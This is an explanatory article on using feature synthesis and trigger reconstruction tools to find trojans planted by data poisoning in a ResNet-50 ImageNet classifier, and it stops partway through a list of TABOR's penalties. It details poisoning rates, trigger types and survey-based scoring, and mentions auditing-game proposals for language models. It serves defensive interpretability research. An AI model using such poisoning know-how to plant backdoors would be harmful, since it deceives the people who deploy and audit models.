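# Feature synthesis tools for discovering trojans and flaws in large image classifiers

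## Background: trojans, spurious features and images made by optimization

A feature synthesis tool builds an image from scratch to produce a chosen response from an image classifier, such as a high score for "goose". If a person can recognize what is in the image, they learn something about what the classifier responds to and may notice a response that nobody wanted. Researchers have tested such tools on classifiers in which they had planted flaws themselves. Understanding those tests requires some knowledge of the classifiers, the flaws they can have, and how to generate an image using a network that normally takes images as input.

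### The classifier

Most of the trials use one kind of network and one dataset, the part of ImageNet used for a yearly recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to check them. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has exactly one of 1,000 labels. Some labels are very specific, including 120 dog breeds.

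The network is usually ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of a design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Successive layers turn this grid into coarser grids with more channels, where each channel is the output of one learned filter at every position. The last grid is 7 × 7 with 2,048 channels. The network averages each channel over the grid, and the resulting 2,048 numbers form the penultimate layer. The final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, and this raw score is the class's logit.

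A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all 1,000 classes, so the probability of "goose" can rise either because the goose logit goes up or because the other logits go down. This matters when making an image to show what the network recognizes as a goose.

### Planted flaws and learned ones

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model so that a specific input feature, the trigger, produces a wrong output chosen in advance, called the target class. Some trojans work on any image, while others work only on images of one source class. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers built a US street sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a special sticker. They were concerned about outsourced training, where a customer pays someone else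 to train a network and receives only the network. A trojaned network can still achieve state-of-the-art performance on the customer's own training and validation samples.

The usual way to plant a trojan is data poisoning. The attacker puts the trigger into a small share of the training images and relabels those images as the target class. During ordinary training, the network then learns to associate the trigger with that class.

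A spurious feature is one that a model relies on because it often appeared with a label in training, though it does not define the label. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food classes. This association arises because photographs of food often include forks, not because anyone planted it.

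Trojans and spurious features differ much more in origin than in mechanism. In both cases, training picks up a regularity in the labelled data, but with a trojan somebody put it there deliberately. Researchers have also made trojans that resemble spurious features and planted spurious features on purpose. Casper and colleagues took photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled them "cicada", which created a trojan whose trigger is an everyday object. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, planted a spurious cue by printing the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of some training images. Whoever plants a trojan knows its trigger, but there may be no one who knows which spurious features a given classifier has picked up by accident.

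### Why a test set misses them

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on held-out images. A trojan's trigger can cause errors there only on images that contain it. If five of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images do, the trigger can lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, and if none do, it has no effect. Denain and Steinhardt trained six ResNet-50 networks with backdoors. Validation accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, while accuracy on images with the trigger was near zero.

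Test sets miss spurious features for a different reason. Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the validation and test photographs by the same procedure as the training photographs, so objects that appear together in training also appear together in the test. A model that relies on forks to recognize food therefore scores higher. This is what Casper and colleagues mean when they write that test sets "can reinforce some problems, such as dataset biases".

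Collecting more test images helps only if the collector guesses correctly what to collect. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail, and they consider this one of the main reasons for wanting interpretable models.

Many interpretability tools start from a dataset, so they can miss flaws that its images don't trigger. Some search a collection of images for those that activate a neuron most. Others compute an attribution map (also called a saliency map), which scores how much each pixel in an image contributed to the output. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, list several problems with the first practice, including that the collection may not contain the informative images. Also, when a picture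 of a bird on a branch activates a neuron, it is unclear whether the neuron responded to the bird or the branch. Casper and colleagues object to both practices because a user who already has images that trigger a flaw can just run the model on them and look at the outputs.

Feature synthesis needs only the model's weights and a search procedure, so it works without the training set, which Nguyen and colleagues note is often unavailable to the person studying the model. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that shaped much of the practice in this area, adds that optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. For example, if a branch often appears alongside the object a neuron detects but does not itself activate the neuron, the search has no pressure to add a branch to the image. The main attraction for an auditor is that the search may reveal a feature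 no one had thought to collect images of.

Datasets also have advantages over synthesis. Their images are real and more varied than those optimization tends to produce, and they include images that cause weak responses as well as extreme ones. An auditor who thinks a synthesized image shows a fork still has to test whether real forks have the same effect on the classifier. Some synthesis methods also depend on data indirectly, because they search the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs.

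### Making an image by gradient ascent

The basic form of feature synthesis is activation maximization, which many researchers simply call feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* credits the core idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. The user picks some number that the network computes and calls it the activation a(x) of the image x. It may belong to a single neuron, to a whole channel, or to a class output. The task is then to find the image x that maximizes

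a(x) − R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural one. No formula gives the answer directly, so the search goes in small steps. It begins with an image of random noise. The network processes the image, and the same backward calculation that serves in training yields the gradient, which lists for each of the 150,528 input numbers how the objective would change if that number went up a little. The search then moves every number a short way in the favourable direction:

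new x = x + ε · (gradient of a(x) − R(x))

Here ε is the step size. The loop runs until the activation passes a threshold or the step limit is reached. Nguyen and colleagues remark that this swaps the roles that images and weights have in training, since the weights stay fixed while the image changes.

Without the penalty, the result is nearly always noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), plain gradient ascent quickly produced images that no person could recognize but that a network assigned to a class with over 99.99% confidence. The objective explains a good part of this, since nothing in a(x) favours images that look like real objects. Photographs make up a vanishing fraction of the possible grids of 150,528 numbers, and training constrains the network's response only on and around photographs. Elsewhere, the activation is easy to raise. For small changes, the rise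 in activation is roughly the sum over pixels of each pixel's change times its entry in the gradient. Tens of thousands of tiny, uncoordinated changes in the right direction can therefore add up to a large rise. Speckle appears before a recognizable feature such as a beak because drawing a beak takes coordination across many pixels.

The model's architecture also contributes to the noise. Convolutions that skip positions and pooling layers that merge neighbouring positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and each step copies some of the pattern into the image. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the explanation and says the rest is not well understood. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a model's output. If the same ascent starts from a photograph of a school bus instead of from noise,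 a change too small to matter to a person can be enough to make the model label the image "ostrich".

One remedy is the penalty R(x). A popular choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckle and low for smooth areas. An early alternative, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), penalizes the squared size of the pixel values. Some researchers blur the image slightly at every step instead of using a penalty. Smoothing weakens edges along with noise, because both are abrupt changes between pixels.

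The other remedy is to change the image slightly at random before each step. The program shifts it by a few pixels, perhaps rotates or rescales it a little, and computes the gradient on the changed copy. In effect, the search maximizes the average activation over many small changes. This discourages speckle patterns that stop working when shifted by one pixel and favors features such as a beak, which still work after the shift. Most practical methods combine these random changes with a penalty, or with a way of representing the image that makes smooth pictures easier to find.

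Both remedies leave open which number to maximize. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* argues for the logit over the probability, because a search can raise the probability by suppressing the other classes. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from logits, but says this may be only because softmax is hard to optimize through. However, an image made by maximizing a logit may not show what distinguishes the target class from similar ones. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score of "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike.

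Maximizing a class's logit can also fail to reveal a trojan because the class's ordinary features maximize it too. In the network that labels forks as cicadas, the "cicada" logit should respond to both cicadas and forks, so the optimization may produce a cicada when the auditor is looking for the fork. Starting again from new noise may not help, because Nguyen and colleagues report that searches from different starting points often converge on similar images. Stronger constraints make the image more realistic, but they do not obviously help find the fork, and with a strong enough model of natural images it becomes unclear whether a feature came from the classifier or from the constraint.

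### Planting a flaw to test the tool

If an auditor sees what might be a fork in a synthesized image, nobody can tell whether the auditor is right without some independent way to know what the classifier has learned. The same problem arises when the auditor sees nothing unusual, because there may have been something to find. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that much of the interpretability field judged its methods by the standard "you'll know it when you see it". They asked researchers to evaluate an explanation by what it helps people do, such as identify errors better.

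Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of interpretability methods by cost. The most expensive kind has experts do the real task. A cheaper kind gives lay people a simplified version of it, and the cheapest replaces people with a numerical proxy, which Doshi-Velez and Kim considered most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of methods. A survey that asks members of the public to pick out the trigger from synthesized images is the middle kind, and an automatic score for the same images is a proxy. Barez (2026) still makes the complaint in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, finding that interpretability methods "rarely connect understanding to action".

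To test whether a tool can find errors in a network, the experimenter must know what the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to introduce them. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub), described an "auditing game" that interpretability researchers at OpenAI were using to measure their progress. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as "rifle". A second researcher is given only the modified network and must work out what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at cases where the network errs. Olah, whose views the post set out, commented that the account was pretty accurate.

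In August 2021 Hubinger turned the game into a research proposal. He added a judge, who specifies what the model is supposed to do and later scores how well the auditor's description matches the attacker's modification. The auditor may inspect the model's internals but sees neither the training data nor the original model. Hubinger was mainly interested in language models, and his long-term aim was to automate the auditor. Casper and colleagues cite his proposal, along with Doshi-Velez and Kim, among the precedents for their own test. Denain and Steinhardt had a similar idea for image classifiers. Their "counterauditing" means planting corrupted models to check that an audit discovers them.

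Experimenters who plant a flaw in a classifier know what a tool should find, so they can count its misses as well as its hits. But the classifier also has whatever flaws it picked up from ordinary training, and a tool that found one of those instead of the planted trojan would be scored as a miss even though it had found a real flaw. Casper and colleagues accept this limitation and call trojan discovery one way of gaining evidence about a tool, not a sufficient measure of its value. They planted twelve trojans in ImageNet classifiers, with triggers that any member of the public could recognize.

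## How the test trojans were planted and discovery was scored

Casper and colleagues put all twelve trojans into a single ResNet-50. They poisoned a small part of the ImageNet training set, then fine-tuned the network (continued its training) for two passes over the set.

Casper and colleagues chose triggers that people can see, because they were testing tools meant to help people and nobody can name an invisible trigger. Security researchers who study backdoors worry most about invisible ones. The triggers were objects and textures that differ from one another. Casper and colleagues drew each trojan's target class, and its source class if it had one, at random from the 1,000 labels. This made the pairings of trigger and target arbitrary, such as a sandwich with a cellphone, so the trigger is unlikely to be part of the target class's ordinary appearance. If a sandwich appears in an image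 optimized for "cellphone", the trojan is the obvious explanation.

### Patches, styles and natural features

A patch trojan responds to a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, pasted into a photograph. Casper and colleagues pasted patches of 64 × 64 pixels, about 8% of each image's area, into one in 3,000 training images. They varied the patch's colours, added random noise and placed it at random. They also blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to associate the target class with sharp edges instead of the emoji.

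A style trojan is triggered by the look of the whole image. Style transfer gives one picture the colours and textures of another while keeping its layout recognizable. Casper and colleagues used it to give one in every 3,000 training images a style such as jaguar fur or wood grain, and relabelled those images as the target class. Because a style has no outline or location, a tool has no single object to draw.

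For the natural feature trojans, Casper and colleagues changed only labels, so that a photograph containing a fork, for example, was labelled "cicada". They used a pretrained detector to find the photographs to relabel, and set its threshold so that about one in 1,500 images got the false label, twice the rate for patches and styles. They chose trigger objects that are not ImageNet classes.

If these rates apply to each trojan separately, each patch or style trojan used about 430 poisoned images and each natural feature trojan about 850. All twelve would then affect roughly half a percent of the 1.28 million training images. The same network also contains four natural feature trojans that Casper and colleagues kept secret, which *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* later offered as a separate challenge.

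The success rate in the table is the share of validation images carrying the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
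| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
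| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill (a wading bird) | 42.8% |

The patch and style trojans work on 82% to 100% of images, but the natural feature trojans work on only 31% to 43%. Variation in the trigger probably explains much of the gap. The emoji was the same in every training image apart from small distortions, whereas real forks differ in size and angle and may be half hidden under food. The detector's threshold may also have left some photographs of forks with their correct labels, which would have weakened the link between forks and the label "cicada". Even 31% is far above the 0.1% expected if the network chose labels at random.

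Fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on clean validation images by 2.9 percentage points, whereas Denain and Steinhardt's backdoored networks lost at most one point. Someone who knew the original network's accuracy could notice the drop, but could not tell from it which classes or objects to look at. In a preprint of the paper, Casper and colleagues reported a loss of less than two points and success on at least 40% of images for three of the four natural feature trojans. In the published table, only the donut trojan reaches 40%.

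Every score in the benchmark comes from this one network. A second fine-tuning run on the same poisoned data might have produced a network that represents the fork or the emoji somewhat differently, and the benchmark cannot measure how much that would change the scores.

### Triggers that work on only one class

Eight of the twelve trojans are universal, and the other four are class-universal, meaning they work only on images of one source class. The strawberry patch, for example, makes the classifier label a red wolf as a goose but should not change how it labels a teapot. Casper and colleagues included both kinds because some failures of image classifiers come from a single confusing feature and others from an unusual combination of features.

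For every image of a red wolf that Casper and colleagues poisoned with a strawberry patch and labelled "goose", they pasted the same patch into an image of some other class and kept its correct label. Without these extra images, the network could fit the data perfectly by learning that any strawberry patch means "goose". With them, that rule would be wrong on half of the images that have a patch, so the network has to take account of both the patch and the animal to fit them all.

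The success rates of the four class-universal trojans are 98%, 92%, 96% and 82%. All are multiples of two, as they would be if Casper and colleagues measured them on the source class's validation images, since ImageNet has 50 per class. If so, the wood grain trojan's 82% means it worked on 41 of 50 ladle images, with a standard error of about five points.

A class-universal trojan should be harder to find by starting from noise and maximizing a logit. The strawberry is supposed to raise the "goose" score only when something like a red wolf is also present, so drawing a strawberry alone should do little to raise the score. Several of the methods avoid this difficulty because they optimize a trigger on a photograph. For the class-universal trojans, Casper and colleagues gave these methods photographs of the correct source class. Feature visualization could not use these photographs because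 it generates the whole image.

### The survey

Each method produced 100 visualizations for each trojan, and the ten with the lowest loss went into the survey. The loss is the quantity that the method minimizes, so an auditor who did not know the trigger could have made the same selection. However, the images with the lowest loss are not necessarily the easiest for a person to interpret.

Casper and colleagues ran ten surveys with 100 contractors each. Nine surveys each covered one method, and the tenth showed the images from all nine methods together, 90 for each trojan. No contractor could take more than one survey, because someone who had seen a clear strawberry from one method might have recognized a vague one from another.

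A survey had thirteen questions, one for each trojan and one attention check. The attention check used an unambiguous visualization, and Casper and colleagues discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. Each of the other questions showed the visualizations for one trojan and eight possible answers. The example question in the paper has a note that algorithms synthesized the pictures, followed by "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" Participants therefore judged only resemblance. They did not have to predict what the classifier would do and could not test a guess on it.

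For the patch and style trojans the eight answers were pictures, and for the natural feature trojans they were words. Casper and colleagues aimed for moderate difficulty by choosing wrong answers that resemble the trigger in colour or meaning. The word lists show how much the difficulty varied:

- **Fork:** car, fork, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet, stapler
- **Apple:** bush, bottle, lettuce, apple, goat, berries, clouds, shoes
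- **Sandwich:** salad, pizza, omelette, sandwich, spaghetti, stir fry, nachos, waffle
- **Donut:** muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, danish, pie, donut, croissant

All eight answers to the donut question are baked goods, so a brown, bready blur doesn't help. A participant has to see something specific, such as the hole. For the fork question, a few thin parallel prongs would be enough, because nothing else on the list has them. A score of 60% on the donut may therefore reflect a better picture than 60% on the fork, so it is safer to compare methods on the same trojan than to compare scores across trojans.

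Surveys of a thousand people are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried scoring the visualizations automatically with CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and a matching description similar lists of numbers. They compared each visualization with each of the eight answers, then applied a softmax to the similarities to get eight confidences that add up to one. For most methods, the score is CLIP's confidence in the true trigger, averaged over the ten visualizations. Two of the methods visualize ten different neurons inside the classifier, most of which may have nothing to do with the trigger, so for these they used only the visualization that CLIP classified most confidently. The CLIP score is an average confidence, while the human score is the percentage of correct answers, so the same number may not mean the same thing on both scales.

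### What a discovery rate can show

The discovery rate is the share of participants who picked the true trigger. If all of them guessed at random, each would have a one in eight chance of being right, so the expected rate is 12.5%. With 100 participants, the standard error around that value is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.125 × 0.875 / 100) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. About 95% of purely random results fall within two standard errors of the expected value, so a score between roughly 6% and 19% cannot be told apart from guessing. A method that scores 18% on a trojan has not shown that it helps at all.

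The standard error is largest when the score is 50%, where it reaches 5 points, the upper limit that Casper and colleagues state. The standard error of the difference between two methods' scores on the same trojan can be as large as 7 points. Two scores near 50% therefore need to be about 14 points apart before the difference is good evidence that one set of images was more helpful.

The benchmark contains 120 human scores, from ten surveys with twelve trojans each. If every participant had guessed on every question, about four of the 120 scores would still have fallen outside the range from 6% to 19%, so an isolated score of 21% is weak evidence.

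Casper and colleagues also average each method's twelve scores. The number of participants makes these averages look more precise than they are. Each rests on about 1,200 answers, so its standard error would be only one point if the answers were independent random guesses. But a method's scores vary greatly from one trojan to the next. One method's ranged from 1% to 99%, with an average of 47%. If the twelve trojans are a sample of the many that somebody might have planted, the standard error of that average is about 11 points. Planting more trojans would reduce this error, but surveying more people would hardly change it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, with only twelve trojans and multiple-choice questions, their results "may be sensitive to aspects of the survey and experimental design".

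### The trouble with forced choice

All of these calculations assume that a person who learns nothing from the images picks an answer at random, which may not be true. The survey had no "none of these" option, so a participant who recognized nothing still had to choose, and would presumably pick the answer that looked most like the pictures. If that answer happened to be the trigger, the method got credit for a discovery.

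Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR, a method for reconstructing triggers. Its images look essentially like random noise, yet it scored 28%, 32% and 45% on three of the four style trojans. The highest score, for jellybeans, is nearly ten standard errors above chance. They suggest that the noisy pattern may have looked more like the correct texture than like the alternatives. The significance test rules out random guessing, but it doesn't establish that people saw the trigger.

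Choosing wrong answers with similar colours reduces the problem but does not remove it. If only one of the eight answers is speckled, most participants will pick it for any speckled image, whatever the image was meant to show. Interpreting a high score properly therefore also requires looking at the images and judging whether someone could have named the trigger without the list of answers.

The same mechanism can push scores far below chance. The donut trigger's target class is the spoonbill, a pink bird. If a method produces an image of pink feathers and the participant must choose among eight baked goods, the best match may well be an iced cupcake. When most participants reason this way, hardly anyone picks the donut.

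Of the 120 human scores, 27 are 5% or lower, where random guessing would produce one or two. Five are zero, and the probability that 100 people guessing at random would all miss the trigger is less than two in a million. In these cases the images steered people away from the trigger. The images may have clearly shown something else, perhaps the target class, or they may have been noise that resembled a wrong answer. The score alone doesn't show which happened. The first may be worse for an auditor, because a clear picture of the wrong thing can make them confident in a wrong answer.

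A better baseline than one in eight would be the rate at which people pick the trigger when the images cannot contain it. An experimenter could measure this by running the same method on the network before it was poisoned and showing participants the resulting images with the same eight answer choices. If 45% of them still chose jellybeans, the trojan would have contributed nothing to TABOR's score.

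## Feature visualization and trigger reconstruction

TABOR is one of the nine methods in the benchmark and reconstructs a trojan's trigger on top of real photographs. Guo, Wang and colleagues introduced it in a 2019 paper of the same name as a way to detect trojans. Four of the other methods are versions of feature visualization. Casper and colleagues made them by combining two ways of storing the image with two choices of what to maximize. Average discovery rates for these five methods ranged from 12%, about the same as guessing, to 37%.

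### Two ways to store the image

Gradient ascent on individual pixel values tends to produce speckled images. The benchmark's two image parameterizations make smooth images easier to reach in different ways.

A Fourier parameterization stores the image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves repeat only a few times across the image and make up its broad areas of colour, while high-frequency waves make up fine detail, including speckle. The search adjusts a coefficient c(f) for each frequency f, and the program turns the coefficients into pixels:

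x = inverse Fourier transform of s(f) · c(f)

Here s(f) is a fixed scale. *Feature Visualization* recommends scaling the frequencies so that they all have equal energy. In photographs, the strength of a wave is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so s(f) is about 1/f. This factor applies both when the gradient passes from the pixels to the coefficients and when the new coefficients are converted back into pixels. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave that repeats 50 times across the image therefore grows 2,500 times more slowly than one that repeats once, if the pixel gradient is equally strong at both frequencies.

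The scaling affects which of many local solutions the search is likely to reach, but it does not rule out any image. *Feature Visualization* notes that the best solutions stay the same, and that high frequencies can still build up when the gradient consistently favours them.

The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. This is a small neural network g that takes a position in the image and outputs a colour:

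(red, green, blue) = g(horizontal position, vertical position; w)

Running g at every position produces the image. The search adjusts the weights w instead of adjusting the pixels directly. Casper and colleagues took this parameterization from *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, a 2018 article by Mordvintsev and colleagues.

A CPPN resists speckle because each weight affects large parts of the picture and affects neighbouring pixels by similar amounts. The gradient for one weight is the sum of every pixel's gradient multiplied by the weight's effect on that pixel. The speckled part of the pixel gradient keeps switching between positive and negative, so most of it cancels in the sum, while the part that favours a broad shape does not. However, a small network cannot draw every image. It can easily produce a bold outline filled with flat colour, but a fine texture that repeats across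 the whole picture is much harder.

### The target logit or ten inner neurons

The two "target" versions maximize the logit of the trojan's target class, such as "cicada" for the fork trojan. The two "inner" versions maximize the activations of single neurons in the penultimate layer, which may respond to the trigger itself.

Casper and colleagues visualized ten of that layer's 2,048 neurons. To choose them, they ran validation images through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and selected the neurons that raised the target logit most on average. For all four versions they used Lucent, a public library for feature visualization.

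The table gives the percentage of participants who picked the true trigger in each test, where guessing would give 12.5%.

| Trigger | Target CPPN | Inner CPPN | Target Fourier | Inner Fourier | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | 97 | 31 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Clownfish | 75 | 64 | 19 | 24 | 15 |
| Green star | 73 | 19 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Strawberry | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 47 |
| Jaguar | 21 | 14 | 35 | 30 | 28 |
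| Elephant skin | 0 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 32 |
| Jellybeans | 1 | 18 | 14 | 26 | 45 |
| Wood grain | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fork | 83 | 39 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Apple | 69 | 47 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Sandwich | 25 | 29 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Donut | 4 | 17 | 17 | 7 | 13 |
| Mean | 37 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

### What target CPPN found and missed

Target CPPN has the highest mean of the five, but most of its scores are far from that mean. It scored 69% or more on five trojans and 25% or less on the other seven. An auditor relying on it would very probably have found the smiley emoji trojan but almost certainly missed the strawberry one.

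The strength of a trojan does not predict whether target CPPN reveals it. The elephant skin trojan works on every validation image, yet no participant identified it. The fork trojan works on only 31% of images, and 83% of participants picked the fork. Some of them may have seen a cicada's thin legs and picked the fork because it was the only answer with prongs, but that could hardly explain the 97% success rate on the emoji trojan or the 73% on the green star.

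The green star result is surprising because the trojan works only on wallets, and a search that starts from noise has no wallet in the image. The final layer may add up evidence, so that a star alone could raise the "orangutan" logit slightly, but not enough to beat the other classes without a wallet. Gradient ascent follows even a small rise. The same reasoning should apply to the strawberry patch, which works only on red wolves, yet just 1% of participants found it, so this explanation is at best partial.

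How easily a CPPN can draw a shape may matter more. An emoji, a star, a fork and an apple all have simple outlines and few colours. Target CPPN scored zero on wood grain and elephant skin, which are textures. The strawberry doesn't fit this pattern either, because it also has a simple outline.

Repeated searches may keep finding the class's ordinary appearance, so Casper and colleagues might have found more triggers by forcing the images to differ from one another. *Feature Visualization* describes a search that produces several images at once and penalizes similarity between them. The program measures similarity by comparing which channels are active together in each image. With this penalty, the images for one neuron showed cats, foxes and cars. According to the article, the penalty can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes. Casper and colleagues do not report using such a penalty,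 and they chose the images with the lowest loss, which would favour whichever feature raises the logit most easily.

### Why the inner neurons did worse

Casper and colleagues conclude that visualizing inner neurons was less effective than visualizing the target logit, and they suggest two reasons. A network may represent a trigger by a pattern of activity across several neurons, so no single neuron's image would show it. Many of the ten neurons may also have little to do with the trigger, so their images distract the participant.

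The difference is less certain than it appears from the two means. Both Fourier versions averaged 12%, so any average difference comes from the CPPN versions. The target CPPN version did better by 13 points on average, but the gap ranged from 66 points in its favour to 17 points against it. If the twelve trojans are treated as a sample, the average gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it is less than two standard errors from zero. For the emoji, green star, fork and apple, though, the target version's advantage is much too large to be explained by who happened to take the survey.

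There is good independent evidence that single neurons can be hard to interpret. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and suggests that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces a newer visualization method, reports channels in an ordinary ResNet-50 that respond to pairs of unrelated things, such as burritos with dogs' bodies, or mattresses with racing cars. Even if such a neuron responded to a trigger, its visualization might show something else.

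Other evidence suggests that a backdoor can depend on rather few neurons. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on images with the trigger than on clean ones. When they kept only the top 1% and set the rest to zero, the backdoor still worked. That layer has 160 neurons in one of their face recognition networks, so 1% is one or two. In a ResNet-50, 1% would be about 20.

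A small group of neurons was enough to activate the backdoor, but other neurons also supported it. In a traffic sign network, Wang and colleagues had to remove nearly 30% of the neurons in the layer to disable the backdoor, and they attribute this to redundancy. Most of their networks were also smaller than a ResNet-50, and they had poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, hundreds of times the share that Casper and colleagues used for each trojan. Still, if a ResNet-50 behaves similarly, visualizing the right ten neurons might reveal a good deal about a trojan.

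The neurons that Casper and colleagues chose may not have been the right ones. The target logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so doubling the activation h_i of neuron i raises the logit by w_i · h_i, where w_i is the weight that connects the neuron to the target class. The average rise is therefore

w_i × (average of h_i over the validation images)

A neuron that responds strongly to the emoji and to nothing else would have an average activation close to zero on ordinary validation images, so it would rank low however large its weight. Wang and colleagues could rank neurons by their response to the trigger because they had images that contained it, but an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such images. Ranking by the weight w_i alone would need no images, but Casper and colleagues did not test that.

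If this selection rule is part of the problem, the inner CPPN should trail the target CPPN by less when ordinary photographs contain the trigger. The results roughly fit this prediction. The inner CPPN scored an average of 32 points below the target CPPN for the four patches, but only 12 points below it for the four natural features. Its best result, 64%, was for the clownfish, a patch trigger, but ImageNet has a class for anemone fish, another name for clownfish, so the network probably had neurons for such fish before it was poisoned. With four trojans in each group, these results are only weak evidence.

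The distraction explanation is harder to check with the human scores, because every participant saw all ten images. The CLIP scores allow a rough test, because for inner neurons Casper and colleagues used only the image that CLIP classified most confidently. On that measure the inner CPPN averaged 0.17 and the target CPPN 0.12, so the inner CPPN was no longer at a disadvantage, which fits the idea that irrelevant images had confused people. But CLIP's scores for CPPN images are weak evidence, because its confidence in the right answer was about zero for the target CPPN's emoji images, while 97% of people chose correctly.

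### How far the Fourier result can be trusted

Casper and colleagues maximized the same target logit with both parameterizations, and the CPPN did 26 points better on average and 85 points better on the emoji. Changing only how the image is stored can evidently make a target that revealed almost nothing reveal a lot, so a failure to find a trojan may be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

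These scores are still not enough to conclude that Fourier parameterizations are bad at revealing trojans. The off-the-shelf code sometimes failed to produce an image, and Casper and colleagues show a plain grey square where all ten attempts failed. They report this for the inner Fourier and inner CPPN versions. Participants could learn nothing from a grey square, so those two scores partly measure the reliability of the software. The target Fourier version also averaged 12%, but they report no such failures for it, so grey squares cannot explain its score.

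The type of network may have contributed. The examples in *Feature Visualization* come from GoogLeNet, an older design than ResNet-50. *VITAL* tests Fourier images made for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on several untampered networks. ResNet-50 assigned only 21% of the images to their intended class, whereas ConvNeXt, a more recent design, assigned 60%. The settings differed from those of Casper and colleagues, but the result suggests that Fourier images from a ResNet-50 are often poor even when the network has no trojan.

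### Reconstructing a trigger with a mask

Feature visualization builds a whole image. Trigger reconstruction keeps real photographs and looks for one small change that makes the classifier give them all the same wrong label. In Neural Cleanse, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, the change has two parts. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the photograph there:

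x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the photograph shows through unchanged, and where m is 1 only the pattern is visible. The search then minimizes

loss(f(x′), target class) + λ · |m|

over many clean photographs x at once. The first term is small when the classifier f assigns the altered photographs to the target class. The second is the sum of all the entries of the mask, so it grows with the area that the change covers. During the search, the program adjusts the weight λ so that more than 99% of the photographs still change label.

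The size penalty makes this search useful for finding trojans. Some pattern will make the classifier label almost any photograph "goose" if it may cover enough of the image. A trojan provides a shortcut to its target class, so the smallest pattern that works for that class should be unusually small. Wang and colleagues repeat the search for every class and flag the classes whose masks are much smaller than the rest, which is how they determine whether there is a trojan. Casper and colleagues didn't need this step because they already knew the target class and needed only a picture of the trigger.

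A reconstructed trigger can reliably fool the classifier without looking like the original. Wang and colleagues planted white squares in networks that recognize digits, traffic signs and faces, and the reconstructed triggers succeeded on more than 97.5% of images. They appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar, but in one face network the mask summed to 171 pixels, compared with 576 for the real square. In two other face networks, with backdoors made by a different attack, the reconstructions appeared in the wrong place, looked different and were at most a sixth of the original size. Wang and colleagues say the reconstructions differ because the network may not have learned the trigger's exact form and because the penalty removes every pixel the attack doesn't need. A person may need those pixels to recognize a trigger such as a clownfish.

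### What TABOR adds

Guo and colleagues examined the wrong answers that this objective produced on a traffic sign classifier. Some were scattered dots, some were very large, some covered the sign itself, and some contained the true trigger along with extra material. They added four penalties to discourage these:

- on the size of the mask, and on any colour in the pattern outside it;
- on differences between neighbouring entries, which favours one compact block over scattered dots;
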